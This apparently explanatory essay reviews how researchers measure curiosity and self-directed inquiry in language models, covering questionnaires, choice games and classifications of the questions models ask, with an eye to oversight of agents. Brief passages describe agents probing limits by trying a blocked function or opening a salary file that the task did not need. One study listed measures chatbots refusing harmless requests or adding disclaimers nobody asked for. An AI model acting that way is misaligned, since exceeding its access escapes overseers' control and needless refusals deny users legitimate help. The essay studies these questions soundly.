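# Measuring curiosity and self-directed inquiry in language models, and why it matters for oversight

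## What curiosity could mean in a language model

Curiosity means seeking information for its own sake. Psychologists have studied it in infants, adults, monkeys and rats for more than a century, and researchers now try to measure it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They give the models questionnaires, grade the questions that models ask, watch how models explore an unfamiliar setting, and record what models do when nobody gives them a task. The interest is partly scientific and partly practical, because people increasingly let these systems work unattended with files, browsers and email accounts. The less a user specifies, the more the system's own tendencies determine what it looks into. This matters for oversight, which is people's ability to predict, watch, check and stop what an AI system does.

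When researchers apply the word "curiosity" to software, they may mean a model's reports about itself, its behavior, or a calculation that steers its choices. Studies often confuse these meanings, none of which implies that the model has feelings.

### From a prompt to an agent

A language model takes a prompt and computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, first so that the model predicts a huge body of text well and then, usually, so that it gives the kinds of answer its developer prefers. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in use as a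 fixed map from context, meaning all the text the model has been given so far, including the tokens already drawn, to next-token distribution. The temperature setting makes the draw more or less random, and the output more or less varied, but doesn't change the map.

A plain chatbot only returns text. An agent is a language model in a loop with tools, so its outputs become actions. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or search the web, the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. A run is one complete record of an agent's steps from start to finish. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses the words transcript, trace and trajectory for much the same thing, and distinguishes this record from the outcome. For example, an agent may end its run by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether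 a reservation exists in the database.

An agent with fixed weights can keep what it learns only in its context or in saved notes. If it reads in a file that a server restarts at midnight, it can use that fact until the sentence drops out of its limited context. After that, it can recover the fact only if it saved a note where it will look again. The next run begins with the same weights. Amayuelas and colleagues therefore distinguish "interaction-level exploration", where actions and context vary around an unchanging predictive function, from "model-level adaptation", where the system's predictions about its surroundings improve. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp, since a model's predictions often become more accurate as relevant text accumulates in the context.

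The same weights behave differently under different prompts, so a "level of curiosity" describes a model together with a prompt, and a test with one wording measures only one such combination.

### Novelty, uncertainty and the information gap

Two psychologists supplied the ideas behind most of the tests. One was Daniel Berlyne, at the University of Toronto, who wanted to explain why a hungry rat may inspect something new before it eats, and why monkeys in a closed box will work for up to 19 hours at opening a door to see the next room. Theories of the 1930s and 1940s, which traced behaviour to biological needs such as hunger, sex and pain, did not easily explain this. In *Curiosidad y exploracion*, the Spanish version of an article that *Science* printed in 1966, Berlyne (1970) held that such behaviour is largely controlled by properties he called "collative", including novelty, surprise,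 incongruity and complexity. The name refers to collation, because each property depends on a comparison, either between parts of a scene or between what is there now and what the observer met before. These properties leave the observer uncertain. For Berlyne, curiosity is the uncomfortable state of lacking adequate information, which drives a search for it.

He tied uncertainty to information theory. In two experiments, he showed people literary quotations, each with two or three possible authors, and told them how many of 100 schoolteachers had supposedly picked each one. People were more curious when there were three candidates rather than two, and when the teachers' choices were more evenly spread. Both factors raise uncertainty as information theory measures it. If the candidates have probabilities *p*, the uncertainty in bits is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all of them. Two equally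 likely authors give 1 bit, three give about 1.58, and two with a 90–10 split give 0.47. The information gain from an answer is the amount by which it reduces this uncertainty.

Berlyne used the term "diversive exploration" for the search for stimulation from any source, as when someone is bored. He thought its motives had little to do with curiosity. Yet Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, follow his earlier work and present it as one of his types of curiosity. The difference matters little for a rat in a maze, but it matters more for an idle agent that hops from topic to topic, because only the broader usage counts that behavior as curiosity.

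Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, interpreted curiosity as a kind of deprivation that arises when someone perceives a gap in their knowledge or understanding. The person must notice the gap, and Golman and Loewenstein (2014), in *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge*, model this with questions and answers. A person may know the answer to a question, may be aware of several possible answers without knowing which is right, or may never have thought of the question. The second case is an information gap, while in the third there is nothing to be curious about. Their example is a professor who wonders whether to look at her teaching ratings. She has a gap about how many students liked her teaching, whereas a colleague who has never thought about ratings has none.

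The account can explain a finding that Kidd and Hayden report from Kang and colleagues' study of curiosity about trivia questions. People were most curious when they had some idea of the answer but lacked confidence in it, and least curious when they had no idea or felt sure. The account also implies that a little information can make people more curious, and that enough information ends their search.

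Golman and Loewenstein do not count wanting information to improve a decision as curiosity. This distinction is clear in theory but hard to apply to agents, since almost anything an agent reads during a task might help with it.

Psychologists have not settled on either account. Noordewier (2020) divides the motive into a wish to end uncertainty and a wish to discover something new. *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* treats the older theories as special cases of a general one, in which the structure of the environment determines whether highly or moderately uncertain things attract attention.

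Researchers who apply these ideas to language models leave out the discomfort and reproduce only the conditions. They show the model something novel or puzzling, or withhold an answer, and observe how it responds. These conditions are harder to create for a model than for a person. An item is new to a model only if it is missing from the training text, which is enormous and which the tester usually cannot inspect. The tester also cannot read a model's uncertainty about the world directly from its next-token probabilities, because a model may divide its probability between "big" and "large" even when the fact it is stating is not in doubt. Amayuelas and colleagues point out more generally that a system can be uncertain about its outputs for reasons unrelated to what it knows about its surroundings.

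### What a model says, does and computes

Suppose an agent has access to a folder of forty files, and a user asks it for a short summary of the project. The log contains forty commands, each opening a different file. When the user asks why it read everything, the agent replies that it was curious.

That run could have several explanations. The developer may have instructed the agent to explore thoroughly before answering. The agent may be imitating a curious assistant, perhaps because of a persona prompt (an instruction telling a model what character to adopt), since its training text contains many examples of eager students. Or it may predict what the files contain and, at each step, open the one it expects to learn the most from. The behaviour is the same in every case, but only the last involves curiosity as a computation. The reply "I was curious" is a self-report that doesn't show which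 explanation is correct, because the model generates it like any other text and could do so in all three cases.

A tester can delete the instruction or swap the persona and see whether the agent stops reading files. The tester can also choose what the folder contains. Suppose the agent cannot tell which of four equally likely programs produced some records, an uncertainty of 2 bits. A settings file that rules out two of the programs provides 1 bit of information, and a second copy of a file the agent has just read provides none. An agent that chooses by expected information gain opens the settings file early and skips a known duplicate. Opening every file is therefore rather weak evidence that an agent chooses this way, however curious it looks, because an agent with no idea where the information lies would do the same.

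Amayuelas and colleagues propose a test of this kind. Researchers give the agent a choice between actions of similar value for its task and check whether it prefers the more informative one. They then disable the internal signal behind the preference and check whether the preference disappears. Amayuelas and colleagues call a system "explicit" if a person can inspect its parts and see from the design whether such a signal exists. In an "implicit" system, any such calculation happens inside the network. Until someone has tested an implicit system, they would say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in it, not that it has none.

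They also insist that the category is "computational, not behavioral". *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "model curiosity" for an observable pattern of asking questions, with no claim about an inner state. The disagreement is partly about a word, and either usage works if a study sticks to it, but the choice affects how far a finding generalizes. A count of behaviour describes what a model did under the conditions tested, while knowledge of the computation gives some reason to expect the behaviour elsewhere. For example, an agent that ranks files by expected information gain will presumably do so in the next folder too, whereas one that is following the instruction "explore thoroughly" may stop when somebody removes it.

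Researchers who study animals have faced this difficulty too. Kidd and Hayden discuss a rhesus monkey that does a colour task to get a look at its surroundings. The monkey may value the view for itself, or it may assume that the view holds something useful. Alternatively, natural selection may have favoured gathering information in most situations because it is useful on average. Kidd and Hayden consider the last possibility philosophically difficult, and for now they define curiosity loosely as a drive for information, whatever its cause.

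Training creates the same hard case in software. If developers reward success at tasks, and wide reading helps with many tasks, a model may come to read widely even when a task doesn't call for it. The reading serves no further purpose in that run, although the model acquired the habit because it was useful during training. Someone deciding which folders an agent can open needs to know about the habit, whether the reading is described as an end in itself or as a means to something else.

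### Asking, exploring and setting a goal

Studies treat several activities as signs of curiosity, and a model may show one without another. Asking questions is the easiest to count, but Borah and colleagues point out that a model's questions serve different purposes. "What format should I use?" manages the task, and "Would you like me to continue?" keeps the conversation going. They count as curious only questions that probe evidence, causes, assumptions or alternatives, such as "What assumptions are you making?" Even a question like that may not show curiosity, because it may be meant to make the user think, as a tutor's question often is, rather than to get an answer.

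Exploring means acting to encounter more of an environment. A simple program can do this without asking questions, by following every link on a website. A chatbot with no tools can ask questions but can't explore anything beyond the conversation.

A self-generated goal is one that an agent sets for itself, rather than one it gets from a user or developer. The goal need not involve seeking information. For example, an agent that nobody has instructed might decide to write a sonnet. When the goal is to find something out and the model has chosen the subject, the activity is self-directed inquiry. Amayuelas and colleagues make a related distinction in scientific work between answering given questions and coming up with good ones. If a user asks an agent why sales fell, the agent may decide unprompted to check the weather records. It has then chosen a step towards a goal that the user set. If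 it had decided by itself that sales were worth investigating, it would have chosen the goal as well. Many systems fall between these cases, so anyone who claims that an agent "sets its own goals" needs to state which choices were open to it.

### Two questions for oversight

A useful measure of curiosity would predict what an agent does when it has discretion, meaning that its instructions leave a choice open. In the earlier folder example, one of the forty files might list salaries, which the agent does not need for its summary. To predict whether the agent opens that file, a questionnaire score or a habit of asking probing questions in chat would have to stay stable when the prompt changes and carry over from the test to a setting where the model can act. The same conditions apply to predicting boundary probing, which is when an agent tests the limits placed on it, for example by trying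 a blocked function.

The other question is what standard to check against. An audit checks an agent's behaviour or records against a stated standard, and the task usually provides much of that standard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international statement of research needs, places defining a system's purpose before building it, and describes verification as assessing whether the system works as specified. Commercial tools follow similar reasoning. OpenAI's *Trace grading*, for example, scores the log of an agent's decisions and tool calls for correctness, quality or "adherence to expectations". If an agent picked its own goal, a reviewer can still check whether it reached that goal, but success shows little about whether anyone should have wanted it, because the agent wrote the specification. Some standards still apply whatever the agent is trying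 to do, such as a rule against opening the salary file. It is uncertain how much of an audit can rest on such rules once the task no longer supplies a purpose.

Accurate forecasts of an agent's behavior would not provide a standard for judging it. An agent that spends every idle hour cataloguing the same folder is predictable, but its owner may still have no agreed way to judge whether it did the job well.

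## Questionnaires and choice games borrowed from psychology

Psychologists often measure curiosity by asking people to rate statements about themselves, and sometimes by watching whether they choose to find something out in a game. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Did Apple Fall*, tried both methods on nine language models from 2024 and 2025. The questionnaire collects self-reports and the games record behaviour, but neither reveals the computation behind an answer.

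### Scores on the curiosity scale

The questionnaire, the Five-Dimensional Curiosity Scale Revised, has 24 statements in six groups of four. There are six groups rather than five because the revision split social curiosity in two. "Joyous exploration" is enthusiasm for new knowledge and experiences. "Deprivation sensitivity" is frustration at an unsolved problem, which is close to Loewenstein's idea of curiosity. "Stress tolerance" is confidence in coping with the anxiety that new things bring, and "thrill seeking" is a willingness to take physical, financial or other risks for new experiences. Overt social curiosity means actively finding out about other people, while covert social curiosity is an interest in them that needn't involve contact.

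The model read a statement, such as "I view challenging situations as an opportunity to grow and learn", and rated how well it described the model, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Wang and colleagues compared the averages with published results from about 500 adults. Five of the nine models illustrate the range:

| | Joyous exploration | Deprivation sensitivity | Stress tolerance | Thrill seeking | Overt social | Covert social |
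|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.58 | 6.20 | 4.40 | 4.71 | 6.25 | 5.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.08 | 4.90 | 3.45 | 1.58 | 4.88 | 2.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.00 | 5.94 | 3.92 | 4.38 | 6.01 | 5.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.60 | 5.45 | 3.75 | 4.18 | 5.28 | 3.60 |
| InternLM3 8B | 5.58 | 5.58 | 4.33 | 4.13 | 5.80 | 4.53 |
| Human sample | 5.03 | 4.54 | 5.36 | 4.93 | 4.86 | 4.16 |

All nine models matched or exceeded the human average on joyous exploration and deprivation sensitivity but fell below it on stress tolerance and thrill seeking.

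Some models answered in odd ways that the averages don't show. GPT-4o's ratings for joyous exploration have a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 0.49, as they would if 58% of the answers were 7 and the rest were 6. DeepSeek's ratings for stress tolerance average 3.92, close to neutral, but their standard deviation is 2.98, almost the largest possible on this scale, so nearly every answer must have been a 1 or a 7.

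### Effect sizes with the wrong sign

To express how far a model lies from the human sample, Wang and colleagues used Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Here *M*₁ is the model's mean, *M*₂ is the human mean, and *s* is the pooled standard deviation, which lies between the standard deviations of the two groups. A *d* of 1 means the two means are one pooled standard deviation apart. For GPT-4o's joyous exploration, the gap of 1.55 points gives a reported *d* of 1.14. The statistic usually compares two groups of people, but here the human spread comes from differences among several hundred people, and the model's spread comes from repeated answers by one system.

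Since *s* is always positive, *d* must have the same sign as the difference between the means. All nine models average below the human 4.93 on thrill seeking, so their effect sizes should all be negative, and the paper's text describes them as negative. But the chart shows +0.44 for GPT-4o and +0.30 for DeepSeek. Dividing the differences in means by the human standard deviation of 1.46 gives about −0.15 and −0.38.

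DeepSeek's charted value for deprivation sensitivity, 3.36, can't be right either. The means are 1.40 points apart and the standard deviations are 1.50 and 1.31, so *d* must be close to 1. Most of the other charted values fit the table of means, which suggests that a few cells are wrong rather than the method. The table is probably more reliable, and it shows that models differ widely in caution. GPT-4o scores only slightly below people on thrill seeking, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 1.58, is more than two standard deviations below them.

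### When perfect reliability means nothing

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads 70 kilos is perfectly consistent and no use for weighing anyone. Wang and colleagues estimated one form of reliability, the consistency of the four answers within a group, with McDonald's omega:

ω = (Σλᵢ)² / [(Σλᵢ)² + Σθᵢ]

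The loading λᵢ describes how closely answers to statement *i* follow whatever the four statements have in common, and θᵢ is the variance left over. If all four loadings are 0.7, each θᵢ is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and omega is 2.8² / (2.8² + 2.04), or 0.79. Researchers commonly want at least 0.8. The human sample reaches that on every subscale, with values from 0.80 to 0.90.

DeepSeek's omega of 1.000 for joyous exploration is the highest in the study. But DeepSeek answered 7 every time (standard deviation 0.00), as would a program that printed "7" whatever the statement said. Loadings describe how answers vary together, so they can't be estimated from answers that never vary. With no shared or leftover variance, the formula for omega becomes zero divided by zero. The reported 1.000 presumably comes from the software or from a convention for such cases.

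Even an ordinary omega means something different for a model. In a human sample, omega is high when people who agree strongly with one statement also tend to agree strongly with the others. A single model is only one respondent, so the calculation uses variation among its repeated answers instead. Gemini's 0.286 for joyous exploration shows that its four ratings did not rise and fall together across repeats, which is different from a person being inconsistent. High values can mislead too. *ActTraitBench* (2026), a test of models' decisions, cites earlier findings that models often agree with conflicting statements, which distorts the usual reliability statistics.

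### What else could explain the choices

Wang and colleagues did not want to rely on self-reports, so they adapted three tasks that psychologists had designed for people.

In the word game, the model sees a nine-letter word with two or four letters missing, guesses the word to earn a bonus, and then decides whether to see the answer. Choosing to see it is supposed to show a desire for information. *Why Did Apple Fall To The Ground* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2025 preprint) reports that models chose to see the answer in 70% to 80% of cases, compared with 37.8% for people.

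Doubt about the guess could produce the same choice. The prompt warns the model that it may be wrong and asks whether it needs to check, and the firmest refusal available is "No need, I know the answer". A model that is bad at the puzzle and estimates its own ability correctly would therefore ask to look more often. Models may well be bad at it, because they process text as tokens rather than letters. A general habit of checking work would also make a model ask to look more often.

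The price of looking is also unclear. The main text of the published paper describes looking as free, but the prompt in its appendix says the model will lose part of its bonus. Giving up money to see an answer is good evidence of curiosity in a person, but weaker evidence in a model, because the model can't spend the bonus.

In the submarine game, a model chooses between two windows. It may know exactly which fish it will see through one, while the other could show any of several species or something unknown. Wang and colleagues add up the uncertainty of the windows a model chooses and use the total as a measure of thrill seeking. Every model scored below the human sample. Llama came closest, with a gap of 15%, and InternLM hardly ever chose an uncertain window.

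The label is doubtful, because looking at a fish through a window involves none of the risks in the scale's definition of thrill seeking. Jirout and Klahr designed the original game to study scientific curiosity in children. A window that may show any of six equally likely fish provides about 2.58 bits of information, and a window with a known fish provides none. A model that sought information for its own sake would choose the uncertain window every time. The result therefore casts some doubt on the conclusion that models are strong on information seeking and weak only on thrills. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models cautious, which is plausible and could be tested by running the game on versions of the same models without that training. A simple preference for whichever option the prompt describes more fully could also explain the choices.

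To measure social curiosity, Wang and colleagues have the model chat for ten rounds with a stranger, played by another language model, and count the model's questions about the stranger's personal life. Asking such questions is also a polite way to keep a conversation going, which chatbots learn to do in training. After the chat, the model guesses which of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types the stranger has, and the researchers keep only conversations with a correct guess, to exclude irrelevant questioning. However, a model that asks more questions probably guesses better, so this filter is likely to remove the conversations in which it asked few. The filter also shrinks a sample of only ten conversations per model.

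### Agreement on average, disagreement by model

Wang and colleagues argue that the questionnaire and the games support each other, because models as a group score high for information seeking and low for thrill seeking on both. But someone choosing between two models needs the one with the higher questionnaire score to also explore more in the games, and the results give little sign that it does.

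Llama 3 8B and InternLM3 8B score almost the same on thrill seeking, 4.18 and 4.13, yet they were at opposite extremes in the submarine game. DeepSeek rates itself far above the human average on both kinds of social curiosity, but Wang and colleagues report in the preprint that it asked the stranger slightly fewer questions than people do. Gemini rates itself average on overt social curiosity and low on covert, yet it asked more questions than people. Some of these mismatches may be noise, given the small samples and only nine models, but the self-ratings are still a poor basis for predicting what a particular model will do.

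### The same scores, two conclusions

In the preprint, Wang and colleagues concluded that models "have the potential to exhibit curiosity similar to that of humans" and were generally more curious than people. In the published version, they say the behaviour resembles human curiosity but does not reflect an intrinsic trait.

The questionnaire scores in the preprint and the published paper are identical to the second decimal place, so new questionnaire data did not cause the change. The preprint mentions ten repeats of the questionnaire and the published paper a hundred, but both numbers probably can't be right for the same table. Four statements asked ten times give 40 answers, whose average must be a multiple of 0.025. Allowing for rounding, 48 of the 54 model averages fit that pattern, so ten seems more likely.

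The published paper instead adds experiments in which persona prompts changed the scores, and it gives more weight to the low omegas. These are good reasons to doubt that a model has a fixed level of curiosity, but they don't show whether it ever chooses an action for its expected information gain. The preprint's more generous conclusion also went beyond the evidence, since a model that imitates a curious person could give the same answers.

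### Do self-reports predict behaviour?

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested the link between self-report and behaviour more directly, though not for curiosity. They gave 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one questionnaire on self-regulation and another on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The models then did tasks with known links to those traits in people. In a card game, a model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over after being told that some carried penalties. In another task, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a conflicting opinion from the user, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer to match. Other tasks measured social bias and whether a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy. The researchers tested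 each model with 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and random seed.

Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the usual threshold, so the answers had some relation to behaviour. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B matched the human direction in 82% of cases and was the only model clearly above chance.

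Han and colleagues also told models to adopt an agreeable character. The models then rated themselves as much more agreeable, with a regression coefficient of 3.95, but the coefficient for giving in to the user was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Anyone who relied on the questionnaire alone would have thought that the instruction had changed the models' behaviour.

One objection is that these questionnaires are a weak test, because even in people, broad traits predict specific actions poorly. Correlations rarely exceed 0.20 (on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared how well the Big Five and statements about the task itself, such as an intention to turn over cards carefully in this particular game, predicted the behaviour of 11 models. When the model answered the statements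 and did the task in one conversation, the specific statements had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour across three tasks, similar to results in people. The best Big Five correlations were no higher than 0.07.

The link weakened when the questionnaire and the task took place in separate conversations. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clear positive relationship overall. For giving in to the user, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The models described themselves in much the same way as before, but their behaviour changed. In the single conversation, the questionnaire was still in the context during the task and seems to have worked partly as an instruction. The correlation for honesty fell less, from 0.67 to 0.53, so self-report still has some use for some traits.

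Another objection is that human personality terms may not fit software. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Answers from 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, formed five highly consistent groups, with reliability of at least 0.93 on a statistic similar to omega. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' writing for the same qualities, their ratings correlated with the self-reports at only 0.09 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it slightly more guarded. Wordiness was a partial exception at 0.40, but 25 models are too few to be sure of even that.

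Contreras also found that using language models as judges can be misleading. On responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with other models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against automated judges would have thought it worked fairly well.

The scores can also change for trivial reasons. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected more than two million answers and found that changing the order of the questions could shift a model's scores considerably. Larger models were more stable, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Rewriting the questions to suit language models did not make the scores more stable.

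### The case for testing anyway

Some researchers are more optimistic. In *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues tested 18 models and found that personality scores were reliable and valid for some of them under particular prompts. The evidence was stronger for larger models and those trained to follow instructions. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) reports that answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 passed several standard checks of validity, while Llama 2's passed all but one.

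These findings conflict less with the negative ones than they appear to, because validity comes in several forms. A model's scores on two tests of the same trait can agree even if they don't predict its choices in a card game. A test may also predict how a model writes without predicting how it acts. In Contreras's summary of the work by Serapio-García and colleagues, prompts that changed a model's personality scores also changed its writing in the expected way. That could be enough for a company that wants a chatbot with a consistent tone.

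Regulation is another reason to develop these measures. Serapio-García, quoted in St John's College, Cambridge's *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, says that rules about chatbots' personalities are pointless unless regulators know what they are measuring. He is right that someone has to develop and check the measures, and questionnaires are easy enough to run on every new version of a model. A sudden change in the scores might prompt a closer look, even if nobody knows what the scores predict.

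For oversight of agents, though, the evidence favours asking narrow questions and testing behaviour separately. The newest models in these studies date from early 2026, and none of the work on those models measured curiosity. An agent's rating of how much it enjoys learning is unlikely to predict whether it will open the salary file in the earlier example. Its answer to a question about that kind of file might, provided that evaluators compare the answer with what the agent does in a fresh conversation. That comparison already requires a behavioural test, so the questionnaire saves effort only if the match holds for files and tasks they haven't tried.

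## The questions models ask

Researchers can also look for curiosity in the questions that models ask people. Questions are behaviour rather than self-report, and public chat logs contain hundreds of thousands of them. A researcher can count how often a model asks questions, sort them by purpose, or calculate how much uncertainty an answer would remove. These measures can give different results. For example, a chatbot that ends every reply by offering to continue asks questions very often, but the answers remove almost no uncertainty.

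### Five questions on demand

In *What Would You Ask When You First Saw a^2+b^2=c^2?*, Javaji and Zhu (2024) built a benchmark of 1,988 statements. Of these, 1,101 are true statements from physics, chemistry and mathematics at three levels of difficulty, 300 concern everyday life, and 587 are deliberately false, such as "The sum of 5 and 6 is 55". They prompted models to imagine being a human who has never seen the statement and knows nothing about it, and to list the five questions that would help most in learning about it. For "Matter is composed of atoms", GPT-4 began with "What is matter?" and "What is an atom?"

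GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 8x7b and Gemini grade each list from 1 to 5 on relevance (how directly the questions concern the statement), coherence (whether they build on one another) and diversity (how many aspects they cover). Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the grades and their justifications, then sets the final score. Its prompt wrongly describes the three graders as human. The graders are also among the eight models under test, although using three limits the effect of any one model favouring its own questions.

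GPT-4 came first in 17 of the 39 combinations of subject, level and measure, Mistral in 15, and Phi-2, a much smaller model, in four. Javaji and Zhu stress that Phi-2 was "equally or more effective", but it would be safer to say that it sometimes did as well as the larger models. All eight models belong to generations released in 2023, although Javaji and Zhu published the final version of the paper in December 2025.

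The grades respond to quality. When GPT-4 deliberately spoiled four of the five questions in a list, the relevance score fell from 4.8 to 1.0. Four graduate students also rated about 1,000 samples and agreed reasonably well with Claude. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66 for relevance, 0.61 for coherence and 0.55 for diversity.

Some of the data look doubtful, though. In a printed example about a rule for logarithms, Gemini's questions include "Why is the answer 8 instead of a different number?", but the rule contains no 8. Gemini may have asked an irrelevant question, or somebody may have matched its questions to the wrong statement. A mismatch would partly explain its low relevance scores.

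A larger problem is that the benchmark can't show whether a model would ask anything unprompted, because the prompt requires five questions from every model. GPT-4 also knows what an atom is already, and is writing the questions a curious beginner might ask because of a persona prompt. That skill is useful in a tutoring program, but it is closer to imitation than to seeking information.

The persona makes the results on false statements hard to interpret. GPT-4, Mistral and the largest Llama 2 model questioned the truth of about 250 of roughly 600 false statements, while GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama 2 questioned 100 to 150. Javaji and Zhu treat a challenge as a sign of critical thinking. But someone who knew nothing about addition would have no reason to doubt that 5 and 6 make 55, so a model that doesn't challenge the error may just be following its instructions. Their example of a challenge,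 "Are there any exceptions to this rule?", would also be a sensible question about a true rule. The counts therefore need to be compared with how often models ask such questions about true statements.

### A statement and no request

A better way to test whether a model tends to ask questions is to give it a statement that invites one and see whether it asks. For *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) wrote 70 such statements, none of which contains a question or a task. Forty describe everyday events, such as a guest walking straight into the host's kitchen, and thirty concern customs in Brazil, the UK and the Philippines.

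They gave the statements to three versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. One had an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Another had all its weights retrained, and the third had no extra training. All three received a prompt that called them "a CURIOUS agent" but didn't tell them to ask anything. Two people then marked whether each reply contained a genuine request for information and whether it was on topic. The two raters agreed on 90% of the first judgments and 81% of the second.

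The version with the adapter asked a question 75% of the time, the fully retrained version 20%, and the version with only the prompt never did. Nearly all the replies were on topic. The prompted model's reply to a statement about football rituals in Brazil starts "As a curious agent, I'm intrigued by" and then describes the rituals. The prompt changed how the model described itself without changing its behaviour, much as happened when Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable.

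The 75% is also hard to interpret, because the adapter's training resembled the test. The training data came from Reddit, and GPT-4o wrote a plausible preceding remark for each question. The model had therefore practised answering a statement with a question, which is what the test rewards. The fully retrained version learned from a different mixture of data, so the gap between 75% and 20% may not be due to the training method. When Borah, Jin and Mihalcea removed the country from the thirty cultural statements, the adapter version asked about 29 of them, up from 27. They expected a rise, because a vaguer statement leaves more to ask about, but a difference of two statements is too small to show that the model responds to uncertainty.

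The test is a small part of a comparison between countries. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea collected questions that people in 18 countries posted on Yahoo! Answers, and asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to write questions as if they came from each country. They scored the style of the questions on features such as ambiguity and open-endedness. Scores varied more between countries for people (standard deviation 0.079) than for the models (0.029). The models' questions were most similar to those of people in Western countries. Llama 3 8B was the most similar to people overall, and GPT-5 was the least.

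The questions also differed in content. A British user asked how the world would be different if Britain had won the War of 1812, and a Brazilian asked whom others would support in a war between the US and Russia. Llama 3 8B, writing as a German or a Briton, generated questions about how families handle conflict and why couples divorce. The prompt may explain some of this, since it calls for questions based on the model's own cultural context, which does little to encourage questions about other countries.

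Borah, Jin and Mihalcea also compared which topics people and models prefer, and found weak or negative correlations, from 0.17 for Llama 3 8B to −0.29 for GPT-4o. These correlations are harder to trust. The researchers ranked human interests by the number of questions on each topic, but for India, Australia, Brazil, the Philippines and the UK, the ranking begins with arts, beauty and business, in alphabetical order. The topics may have been tied and then listed alphabetically.

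### Sorting questions by purpose

In their October 2026 paper, Borah and colleagues used four public collections of conversations to find out what questions models ask when nobody is testing them. They classified the questions using a scheme with twelve types. In the examples below, a hypothetical user wants help with a letter to a landlord about a rent increase.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
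| Curiosity-oriented | Information gap | What do similar flats nearby cost? |
| | Causal | Why has the landlord raised the rent now? |
| | Exploratory | What could you ask for besides a lower rent? |
| | Reflective | How sure are you that the increase is unfair? |
| | Perspective-taking | How might the landlord see it? |
| | Counterfactual | What would you do if the landlord refused? |
| Task or conversation | Context request | What is the landlord's name? |
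| | Clarification | By "soon", do you mean this month? |
| | Task management | Should the letter be formal? |
| | Engagement | Would you like me to go on? |
| Problematic | Privacy probing | How much money do you have in the bank? |
| | Leading | Surely you should just refuse to pay? |

A program picked out about 310,000 sentences that looked like questions. GPT-5-mini then read each one in context, discarded about a quarter (such as quiz items and lines of dialogue in a story), and classified the rest.

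Borah and colleagues report that 17–28% of questions were curiosity-oriented, depending on the collection. The counts in their table give 16.8% to 26.2%, but these are shares of all the sentences the program picked out, including those that GPT-5-mini rejected. As a share of the questions it accepted as real, the same counts give 21% for LMSYS-Chat-1M, 28% for OASST1, 29% for ShareGPT and 39% for WildChat.

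Three people checked 260 of GPT-5-mini's classifications. They agreed with the model on whether a question was curiosity-oriented in 92% of cases (kappa 0.82), and on its type in 88%. On the 20 items that all three labelled, they agreed with one another about curiosity 80% of the time. That sample is tiny, but it suggests that the remaining disagreement comes as much from the categories as from the model.

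Information gaps and context requests are the hardest types to tell apart because both ask for a missing fact. An information-gap question is meant to deepen someone's understanding, while a context request is meant to help the model do the task, but asking what similar flats cost could do either. The printed instructions for GPT-5-mini have only one category for missing facts, so the type presumably depended on its separate judgment of whether the question was curious. Information gaps were among the most common curiosity-oriented questions, so classifying them slightly more strictly could lower the headline figure a good deal.

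Models mostly asked about information gaps, causes and further possibilities. They seldom asked users to examine their own assumptions, consider another person's view or imagine different circumstances. People often ask about causes too. *Quriosity* (Ceraolo, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) gathered 13,000 questions that people had put to search engines, chatbots and each other, and found that up to 42% were causal. The two classification schemes differ too much for a direct comparison, and people seeking help ask for different reasons than an assistant giving it.

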